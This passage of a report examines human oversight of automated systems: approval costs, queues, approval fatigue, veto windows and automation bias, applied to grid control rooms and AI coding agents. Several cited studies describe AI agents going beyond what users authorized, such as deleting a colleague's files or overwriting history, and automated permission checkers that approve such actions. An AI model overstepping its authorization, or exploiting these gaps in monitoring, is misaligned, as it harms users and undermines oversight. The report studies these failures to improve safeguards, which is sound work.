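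Automation can also give people more control, although a single scale from manual to automatic suggests that they lose control as machines gain it. In Spain before the 2025 blackout, operators switched the shunt reactors by hand and could not connect the spare ones in time. If the reactors had switched automatically at a voltage the operators set, the operators would have given up individual switching decisions but probably had more control over the voltage.

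A system's assigned level of autonomy can stay the same while conditions change. Software that handles one overloaded line well may have no tested remedy when three lines are out. It should then have less authority, but a fixed level doesn't reflect that. Telecoms Tech News advises buyers to ask what falls outside the standard flow, how often that happens, and who is on duty when it does. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposed grid assistant that would warn operators in advance when its confidence in its actions was low, which would help if its confidence estimates were accurate.

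Levels also describe how much authority a system has, not how well it performs. Software that isolates the wrong router half the time could still fit the description of Level 4 if it does the analysis, makes the decision and carries it out. TM Forum measures results separately, with indicators such as average repair time. EASA likewise separates the AI level from the assurance level, which depends on how critical the system is. Its guidance for Levels 1 and 2 initially excludes machine learning from the most critical functions, even if the software only assists a pilot.

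Researchers also doubt that levels of autonomy predict how operators behave. In a response to the automation researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models based on human information processing may not describe operators in complex systems. They point to a "frustrating discrepancy" between what the models predict and what happens in practice. A company therefore can't tell from the level alone how closely its control-room staff will watch the software.

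Despite these problems, levels can make contracts, tests and permissions more specific. TM Forum's *Autonomous Network Levels Evaluation Methodology v1.2.0 (IG1252)* (2023) gives companies a standard way to assess a network "or part of a network", so a buyer can ask two suppliers to score the same scenario. In aviation, the AI level helps determine which objectives a developer has to meet. EASA reports that certification projects already apply its first two concept papers. Its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* bases planned rules on the guidance for Levels 1 and 2.

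This defense works only if the level is defined for a specific task and conditions. If a contract promises only "Level 4 grid management," both sides could disagree after an accident about what that means. A more useful contract would let the software switch two named substations when a particular line exceeds its limit, after a two-minute veto window, provided no other line is out of service. In all other conditions, the software would need approval. The buyer could test those terms against past overloads, and engineers could program them into the control system.

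## Approval before each action: its delay and what it catches

An engineer has to approve each action grid software takes, except under conditions in which a contract lets the software act alone. More requests lengthen the wait and may also make the engineer less attentive.

### Choosing between a person and a machine

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a way to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. They compare expected values, meaning average results over many cases. The comparison needs the rates at which each misses failures and raises false alarms, the share of cases that are real failures, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. If only errors have a cost, the average cost per case is

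The average harm per case from errors in approval is (share of failures × miss rate × harm from a miss) + (share of normal cases × false-alarm rate × harm from a false alarm).

Suppose a missed failure costs $100,000 and a false alarm costs $1,000. An engineer misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal cases, while software misses 5% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of normal cases.

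| Share of cases that are failures | Engineer's cost per case | Software's cost per case |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | $210 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $30 | $55 |

The software is the better choice when one case in 100 is a failure. If only one in 1,000 is a failure, the engineer is better, even though neither's skill has changed, because false alarms then make up most of the software's cost. The two cost the same when about one case in 376 is a failure.

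When each action needs approval, the software proposes it and an engineer checks it, so the engineer adds value by catching the software's mistakes. Even an engineer who would do the whole job worse than the software can be a useful check, while a more skilled one may add little if they misjudge the same cases as the software.

### When approval is worth the wait

The formula used for router B2 treated the cost of delay as a single quantity. To show what a longer wait costs, let *c* now be the cost of delay per minute and *t* the delay in minutes. *H* is still the harm a wrong action does, *q* is the chance that a proposed action is wrong, and *r* is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops. If the reviewer never rejects a good action, approval pays when

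*q* × *r* × *H* > *c* × *t*.

Suppose 1% of proposed actions are wrong, a wrong action does $500,000 of harm, and delay costs $200 a minute. Without a check, each action does $5,000 of harm on average. A ten-minute approval costs $2,000, so the reviewer has to stop at least 40% of wrong actions to justify the delay. Halving the error rate or the harm per wrong action, or doubling the cost of the delay, would raise that share to 80%.

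| Change to the example | Share of wrong actions the reviewer must stop |
|---|---:|
| None | 40% |
| Approval takes 2 minutes | 8% |
| A wrong action does $5 million of harm | 4% |
| Delay costs $1,000 a minute | Impossible (200%) |
| Only 0.2% of proposals are wrong | Impossible (200%) |

The last row means that better software can make approval a waste of time even if the reviewer is as good as ever.

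Wrongly rejecting good actions raises the share of wrong actions a reviewer has to stop. If the reviewer rejects 2% of good actions, and each of those rejections costs $20,000, the cost of reviewing an action rises by about $400. The reviewer then has to stop 48% of wrong actions.

*H* is an average, so it can also obscure rare disasters. It could be $500,000 because one wrong action in 1,000 blacks out a region and does $500 million of damage. A company that couldn't survive that loss might reasonably require approval even when expected value favors acting without it. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value.

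### The queue in front of the reviewer

The delay includes the time a request spends waiting for the reviewer to finish other requests. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random, one reviewer takes them in turn, and some reviews happen to take longer than others. If the reviewer can complete *m* reviews an hour and *a* requests arrive each hour, the mean delay, including the review itself, is

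1 / (*m* − *a*) hours.

A reviewer who needs five minutes per request on average can complete 12 an hour. The table uses the same costs as before.

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean delay | Share of wrong actions the reviewer must stop |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 50% | 10 min | 40% |
| 8 | 67% | 15 min | 60% |
| 10 | 83% | 30 min | Impossible (120%) |
| 11 | 92% | 60 min | Impossible (240%) |

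Increasing the number of requests from 6 to 10 an hour triples the delay. Waiting then costs $6,000 per action, more than the $5,000 of harm that even a perfect reviewer could prevent. Yet the reviewer is idle a sixth of the time, so a manager might think there is room for more requests.

At 10 requests an hour, adding a second reviewer to the same queue would cut the delay from 30 minutes to about 6. The first reviewer could also cut it to 6 minutes alone by spending three minutes on each request instead of five, but would probably catch less. Suppose rushing reduces the share of wrong actions stopped from 80% to 30%. With one reviewer, rushed reviews still produce a net gain of $300 per action, while careful ones produce a net loss of $2,000 because of the queue. An overloaded reviewer therefore has good reason to hurry. Two careful reviewers would produce a net gain of about $2,800 per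 action, or $28,000 an hour, far more than the second reviewer's pay.

Real requests arrive less evenly than those in the model. A storm or a failed router can produce dozens within minutes, when delay does the most harm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for AI agents acting faster than people can review. It warns that saturation can set in unnoticed, long before any particular failure gets past review.

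### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions, most of them harmless. Much of the evidence comes from programmers who use AI agents to write software. Claude Code, one such agent, made by Anthropic, originally asked for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests and over time stopped paying close attention to them.

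Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit rather than growing trust, which matters if a company uses past approvals to decide which actions the software may later take without asking.

Some users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had allowed all actions without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds in a session.

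If reviewers tire enough, asking them for more approvals can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this with 125 actions by a coding agent, 83 of them dangerous. Software scored each action's risk and sent the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer had to check everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. The best result came from sending 64% of actions to the reviewer, though 42% of the dangerous ones still got through. When fatigue set in after 50 reviews instead of 25, it was best to send 72%.

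Turan assumed the decline rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation shows only what would happen if fatigue had that effect. The set of actions was also unusually dangerous, so 64% and 72% aren't suitable targets for a control room.

Few studies measure how people's behavior changes with repeated use of an algorithm. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that assist human decisions, most of them in medicine. Only 51 considered whether people behave differently after using the algorithm many times. Averaging early and late decisions together can make a human check appear effective when it has already stopped working for experienced users.

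### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of approval in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and a research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behavior it measured.

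Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An AI model used as an automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall in longer sessions.

| | Tester stopped the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Checker blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Checker allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers would have added very little to the checker, since they stopped only six of the 116 commands it allowed. If either the testers or the checker could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the checker alone.

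With the costs from the earlier example, review is worth a delay of up to 3.4 minutes if the reviewer stops 13.6% of wrong actions, and up to 1.25 minutes if the reviewer stops 5%.

There is reason for some caution about these results. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study when it made the checker the default for most individual and team plans. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command did damage, so they may have been less careful than an engineer responsible for a live network. They also knew about the evaluation, which could have made them more careful. Fatigue may explain only part of the fall from 17% to 5%, since testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. The catch rate also doesn't measure how often good actions were wrongly blocked, so a checker that blocked everything would have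 scored 100%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. An AI model graded the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of prompts for single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click by reflex. The approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 99% of actions if only 1% were wrong. The comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so the same people do push back on some requests. But many of those rejections may come from users who wanted the work done differently,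 rather than from users who thought the plan was dangerous.

Despite the results, Anthropic recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems customers depend on), and almost all of a control room's work is of that kind.

### A short session with many bad actions

People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated AI assistant through one day. Seven of the assistant's 18 proposed actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was traveling. The prompts described each action in plain language.

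| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time spent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The person approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| An AI model allows some actions and sends the rest to the person | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| The person sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

More than a third of the proposals were unrequested, so participants had frequent reminders to stay alert. A day with 18 prompts also gave them little time to tire. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones.

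Participants whose model screened the actions saw fewer prompts and spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with 8 seconds for those asked to approve every action, but they blocked no more of the unrequested actions. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to them, and they approved 46% of those prompts. The seriousness of the action affected decisions more than the number of prompts did. Among participants asked to approve every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, while 21% allowed the public post.

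Requiring approval also blocked some useful work. That group completed 94% of the actions the tasks required, so it wrongly rejected about one in 17.

### Automated screening first

If software screens proposals first, engineers can spend their time on the doubtful ones. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them wrong, and the software flags nine of the wrong ones and 20 of the good ones. An engineer then reviews 29 proposals, almost a third of them wrong, instead of 1,000. At that rate, a ten-minute review is worthwhile even if the engineer stops only 1.3% of the wrong actions.

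But a flagged action still goes ahead if the engineer approves it. If the engineer still approves 60% of the wrong actions they see, about six of the ten get through, the same as when they reviewed everything. The company avoids 971 delays but is no safer unless the engineer pays more attention to flagged actions or the checker blocks some of them outright.

Anthropic's checker screens an agent's actions in two stages. A quick filter errs toward blocking, and a slower stage then reconsiders whatever the filter flags. Actions that only read data skip the checker, as do edits to files inside the user's project, which the user can review and undo. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's own staff, the filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the slower stage reduced that to 0.4%. When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After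 three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks a person.

The slower stage also let more bad actions through. The complete checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Anthropic describes the checker as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure."

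Willison (2026), a software developer, is convinced that the checker is better than constant approval prompts, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

An outside test of the checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code found far more misses (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). The agents handled routine operations work, such as restarting services and deleting old files. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorized.

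These actions looked normal, unlike the commands in Anthropic's study. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from certain experiments but didn't mention that it could delete only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved. Of the 143 actions beyond the permitted scope, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A human reviewer who didn't know the rules would have missed these violations too.

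After Yang and colleagues wrote the missing rules into the requests, the checkers missed between 8% and 26% of those 132 actions, down from between 67% and 92%. They also blocked fewer legitimate actions. Using a stronger AI model as the checker did not reliably help. When the agents were given the rules and repeated the tasks, none proposed an action outside the permitted scope.

The same gap can arise on a power grid. A checker can't determine from an instruction to relieve an overloaded line that a neighboring company owns one of the substations, or that a crew is working on a particular cable. An experienced operator may know both even if nobody has written them down. Before a company replaces operators' approval with automated screening, it has to write down the rules its operators apply from memory.

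### Fewer and larger decisions

A company can also ask engineers to approve a whole plan instead of each command. Suppose a maintenance job takes 20 commands and each approval takes ten minutes. Approving each command adds 200 minutes, while approving the plan adds ten. If each command has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the plan has an 18% chance of containing at least one mistake, so the reviewer has more reason to look closely at the plan than at a single command.

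*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval of each action as already under strain and lists reviewing plans as one alternative. It also suggests letting people change a proposed action rather than only accept or reject it.

Approving the plan protects the network only if the software follows it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent's plan accurately described what it would do. To make that assumption safe, the control system has to compare each command with the approved plan and request new approval for any departure.

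Asking people to approve larger decisions also doesn't guarantee independent judgment. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to study data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. The analysts made four decisions about method, each with two defensible options, and the agent favored one of the two at random. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. When they explained their choices afterward, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

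Both options in that experiment were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the analysts might have resisted a bad option. But control-room decisions often involve similar judgments, such as which of two workable switching plans carries less risk. An engineer who approves the software's recommendation may believe they decided independently when the recommendation determined their choice. Asking engineers to write down their own choice before they see the recommendation would show how often the two agree, but it takes longer.

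### Approval for costly or irreversible actions

Actions differ far more in the harm they can do than in the time they take to review. If 1% of proposed actions are wrong and each review costs $2,000, then even with a perfect reviewer, review is worthwhile only for actions whose errors would do more than $200,000 of harm. Wrongly restarting a monitoring program would do much less harm than that, while wrongly disconnecting a substation may do far more.

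*H* is lower for an action that can be undone, because the harm lasts only until someone notices and reverses it. In its response to a US government consultation, Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Less harmful actions could run under supervision, where a person can step in but doesn't have to approve each one.

Sorting the actions is difficult. Turan had an AI model label 125 actions as three different reviewers might. The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 safe, while the "cautious" one considered 45 safe. Real engineers might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but a company can expect disputes about which actions are safe.

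Yan's experiment also gives a reason not to leave each user to decide which actions need approval. Participants who set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This postponed most of the decisions until the prompts came, and participants then approved 67% of the unrequested actions. Some of these participants joined the study after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

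An operating company can do better if its engineers agree on the list in advance and test it against past incidents. Like a level of autonomy, the list has to allow for changing conditions, such as another line being out of service.

### Reviewers with time and evidence

A reviewer can't judge an action from a prompt that doesn't show its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 31 reports of damage to prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine even though the script can contain any command. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

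For a switching action on a power grid, useful evidence would include the simulated load on each nearby line after the switch, the customers who would lose power if the simulation was wrong, and the time needed to switch back. It should also include the remaining time budget, so the engineer knows whether there is time to check further.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, rotating reviewers before their attention fades, and training them to recognize fatigue. They also want reviewers to keep practicing the underlying work, because people who only approve may lose the skill to notice an error. They note that the user of an AI agent often has to get a task done and judge the agent's actions at the same time. The same conflict arises when an engineer under pressure to restore service also has to approve the software's repair. A colleague without that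 pressure might review it more critically, but would need time to understand the situation.

These measures cost money, and the argument for them is stronger than the direct evidence that they work for AI agents. A company can use the method of Anthropic's study to test whether its own reviewers are worth the delay. It occasionally shows an engineer a harmful proposal that the system will never carry out, then counts how many the engineer rejects. If engineers reject 12 out of 30, the estimate of *r* is 40%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%, so a useful estimate takes many more trials. Planted proposals could distract an engineer from the fault during a real emergency, so the company would have to run them in quieter periods or in a simulator. Engineers probably catch more under those conditions than at the height of an incident.

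## Supervision with the power to veto or take over

Requiring an operator to approve every action can delay urgent repairs, and approval fatigue can make the operator's checks less careful. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the software acts without approval, but the operator can veto an action it has announced by responding within the veto window. An operator who decides that the software is failing can also take over and run the system by hand.

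A veto concerns one action, which the operator is prompted to consider when the system announces it, whereas a takeover often begins without a prompt. To take over, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out what state the system is in, and then control it.

### How long a veto window should be

A veto works only if the operator sees the announcement, recognizes that the action is wrong and cancels it before the countdown ends. Suppose operators take 5 minutes on average to respond, and their response times follow an exponential distribution, in which many responses are quick and a few are very slow. The share of vetoes that arrive within a window of *w* minutes is then

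1 − *e*^(−*w*/5).

A 2-minute window allows 33% of vetoes and a 10-minute window allows 86%. The window has to last 15 minutes to allow 95%.

With short windows, probably even fewer vetoes arrive in time than the formula gives, because it includes some responses made within seconds, before anyone could have read the proposal. If reading takes at least one minute and the rest of the response averages four minutes, only 22% of vetoes arrive within a 2-minute window.

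A longer window lets the operator catch more mistakes but delays every good action. The table uses the figures from the approval example, where 1% of actions are wrong, a wrong action does $500,000 of harm and delay costs $200 a minute. It also assumes the operator would recognize 60% of wrong actions, given enough time.

| Veto window | Vetoes that arrive in time | Harm avoided per action | Cost of waiting | Net gain |
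|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 min | 33% | $990 | $400 | $590 |
| 5 min | 63% | $1,900 | $1,000 | $900 |
| 10 min | 86% | $2,590 | $2,000 | $590 |
| 15 min | 95% | $2,850 | $3,000 | −$150 |

The best window in this example is about five and a half minutes. Beyond that, another minute of waiting does more harm than the extra vetoes prevent.

If the operator had a button to run the action immediately, answered every announcement, and released the good actions early, a 10-minute window would delay the average action by only 4.3 minutes, and the net gain would rise to about $1,730. Long windows would then cost little, unless the operator was too busy to answer or the problem couldn't wait.

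The time available also limits how long the veto window can be. A window as long as the final 84 seconds before the Iberian grid collapsed would have been long enough for about 24% of vetoes and would have left no time to act. If a line can stay overloaded for 30 minutes, a 10-minute window leaves 20 minutes for the remedy.

If a company uses average response times to set one veto window for all conditions, the window can be too short during a major disturbance. Announcements then arrive together while the operator is answering calls and alarms, so responses slow down just when a wrong action could do the most harm. Sending each announcement to two engineers would help if they responded independently, but each might leave the check to the other. With independent responses, the first would come after 2.5 minutes on average, and 55% of vetoes would arrive within a 2-minute window.

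### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants, describes a further problem with takeover. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can. The operators keep the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, including control of the plant when something has gone wrong. Those tasks take more skill than normal running, and automation has removed the daily practice that maintained that skill.

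An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overcorrects and makes the output swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only been watching may control the plant like a novice again. That operator will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy adjustment.

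Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. In manually controlled plants, some operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over in an emergency does not have that time and has to act on very little information.

Monitoring an automated system is a poor substitute for controlling it. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, but somebody still has to notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Researchers call this kind of sustained attention *vigilance*. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a review of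 later work, lists slower responses when automation handles routine tasks as one way controllers' attention fails.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. In 1985, the autopilot of a China Airlines Boeing 747 compensated for an engine that had lost power. The aircraft eventually rolled over and dived thousands of meters before the crew recovered it. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) cites the incident as an example of a crew failing to monitor engine thrust. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously and monitor the quantities they control for unusual movements.

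Companies often install automation because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster. An operator may then be unable to verify each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge suggested several remedies. A plant should shut down automatically when doing so is simple and cheap. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if none is possible and a failure would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built. To prepare for slower failures, operators could control the process by hand for a short period each shift or practice in a simulator. Their training should cover general strategies, because instructors can't simulate faults nobody has thought of. The most reliable systems may need the most training, since their operators get the least practice.

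This argument is based on a modest number of studies and doesn't measure how often takeovers fail. How far it applies depends on the job. Bainbridge accepted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience. Alibaba Cloud's engineers still handle many incidents every week, so they probably stay in practice with the kinds of fault that reach them, but they may lose skill at the kinds that software now clears.

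### Complacency and automation bias

Operators can also fail to take over because they don't notice that they need to. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on two related causes, complacency (monitoring automation too little) and automation bias (giving automated advice too much weight). Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

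Automation bias leads to errors of omission and errors of commission. An operator makes an error of omission by overlooking an overloaded line because the software raised no alert, and an error of commission by accepting the software's proposal to switch the wrong line.

In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had participants steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while automation monitored the engines. Participants whose automation had constant reliability caught about 33% of its failures, compared with about 82% for those whose automation alternated between high and low reliability. When participants had only the engines to watch, they caught nearly all the failures.

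Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not remove complacency, and instructions did not prevent automation bias. They traced both largely to how people divide their attention. An operator with three jobs has good reason to look less often at the one that rarely needs intervention, so complacency is not necessarily laziness. A company that wants closer monitoring may therefore have to reduce its operators' other work.

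*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively. More reliable software can still make a company safer, but the company should expect operators to catch a smaller share of the failures. Suppose software fails 100 times a year and operators catch 80% of the failures, so they miss 20. If better software fails only 10 times, operators might catch 40% and miss six. The company is still safer unless each missed failure does more than three times as much harm as before.

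### The lumberjack effect

A higher degree of automation should improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails. Wickens and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested this with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Many of the papers did not report effect sizes, so within each experiment the team ranked the conditions from least to most automated and ranked their results, treating differences in results that weren't statistically significant as ties.

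They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. For each pair of conditions, one checks whether the more automated condition also had the higher score. Without ties,

tau = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs.

Suppose an experiment compares manual work, advice and full automation. If performance rises at each step, all three pairs agree and tau is 1. If advice gives the best performance and manual work the worst, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or .33. If performance falls at each step, tau is −1.

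| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---:|---:|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | .51 |
| Manual performance after the automation failed | 9 | −.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |

Situation awareness is the operator's understanding of the system's current state and where it is heading. All three averages differed significantly from zero in the direction the team predicted.

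Tau measures how consistently a result rises or falls with automation, but not by how much, so an average of −.34 could reflect small or large losses. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, showed no relationship in four and rose in two. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants.

The pattern was stronger in six experiments where the automation went from helping with analysis to helping choose the action. The average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for manual performance after a failure. One explanation is that people remember a situation better when they have had to choose the response themselves.

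The −.90 result is less solid than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, and the team made the comparison after seeing the overall results. It supports the team's recommendation to keep operators involved in some decisions if they may have to take over, but it doesn't establish a safe level of automation. The team doubted that one exists, since each increase seemed to bring some added risk.

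An experiment with a simulated NASA robot arm compared manual control with supervision of an autopilot. Participants moved the arm toward a target by hand, by hand with an orange line showing the right path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. According to Wickens, the line improved speed and accuracy, and the autopilot improved them further. After six correct trials, the system received wrong coordinates that led the path into a table, and the proximity warning also failed. The autopilot group then did worst, while participants steering along the line themselves did little worse than those without any aid.

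### The nuclear control-room dispute

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a simulator of a full nuclear control room. The crews used a computerized system that helped carry out operating procedures. They worked without automation and with three degrees of it.

In each scenario, a valve in the pressure relief system stuck open. The procedure system then couldn't continue because the plant had not met the conditions for the next step. The crew had to find the problem and close a separate valve to stop the loss of coolant.

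Situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the prediction. The researchers found no significant effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that the study hadn't really tested their prediction. Their main objection was that a valve had failed while the support system kept working. In the earlier experiments, the aids themselves had failed, either by disappearing or by giving bad advice. A system designed to help crews manage faults might well help more if it did more of the work.

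They also objected that eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The same eight crews worked at every degree of automation. The study didn't measure performance when everything worked, so it couldn't show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures.

The measure of situation awareness was also disputed. Crews rated how important various plant measurements were to the scenario, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, which fits the lumberjack effect.

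Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios and still found no significant effect on response time or task performance. The expanded analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for. They suggested that the crews' complaints might reflect unfamiliarity with the new system. They also noted that the 2014 meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect measures of situation awareness, such as operators' errors.

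The disagreement about the valve is partly about what counts as an automation failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) uses three aviation incidents to challenge narrow definitions. Automation can work exactly as designed and still leave the crew without its help, for example when a sensor supplies bad data. Similarly, automation that can't get past a stuck valve has stopped working from the operator's point of view.

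A company may face both of these risks. Grid software might halt because a circuit breaker won't open, or it might propose opening the wrong breaker with no sign of a problem. The nuclear study is evidence mainly about the first situation, and a single study of eight crews can't establish that professionals are immune to the lumberjack effect. The meta-analysis relied mostly on students doing simpler tasks, so how strongly the effect applies to professionals can't be determined from it.

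### Later experiments

Later studies suggest that noticing a failure and recovering from it are separate problems. In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022), participants tracked and classified vessels around a simulated submarine. Some had no automation, some got recommendations, and others had software that classified the vessels for them. Late in the task, the automation began misclassifying vessels.

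Participants whose software acted for them showed no loss of situation awareness and did the manual task as well as those who had never had automation. But they were less likely to detect the failure than those who got recommendations, and right after the failure they classified less accurately than those without automation. In this experiment, the main danger was that people wouldn't realize they needed to take over.

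In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested whether the degree of automation affects how quickly people take over. In a simulation of air traffic control, 204 students used software that either highlighted aircraft on converging paths or moved them apart automatically. The software missed six of 30 conflicts. Students with highlighting resolved the missed conflicts faster than students whose software normally resolved conflicts for them. Students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when they felt more tired than usual or felt their workload was heavier.

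Those students were frequently reminded to stay alert because their software missed one conflict in five. In a similar simulation with 192 participants, the automation failed only once. Participants who had only highlighting, the lower level of automation, missed its failure 42 percentage points more often than participants with automatic resolution missed a failure of that aid, apparently because they relied on the highlighting to know where to look. When participants had both aids and only the automatic resolution failed, the highlighting still marked the conflict, and they detected the failure about 24 seconds faster than those with automatic resolution alone.

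That result fits poorly with the simple rule that more automation makes failures harder to handle. It suggests a company should also consider what will draw the operator's attention if the software fails. An alarm that relies on the same data as the software may fail with it, as the proximity warning did in the robot-arm experiment.

Other displays can help operators too. Wickens describes a study of 48 people with experience in air traffic control. After a period of good advice, their software recommended a maneuver that would have put one aircraft in another's path. Performance fell sharply at this first failure, but much less among participants with an extra display showing aircraft altitudes. The display also slightly improved routine performance. Wickens notes that the study didn't test failures at a lower degree of automation, so it can't show whether the display removes the trade-off.

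Evidence from rail signaling, another complex setting, favors automation. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* compared levels of automation and found that perceived workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and that performance varied least between participants at the highest level. But a disrupted train service, like the stuck valve, is a problem for the automation to help with and not necessarily a failure of the automation.

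None of these studies tested how licensed operators respond when a usually reliable support system gives them a dangerous answer. Until researchers run that test with enough crews, it will remain unclear how far the lumberjack effect applies to control rooms.

### A fighter jet that acts at the last moment

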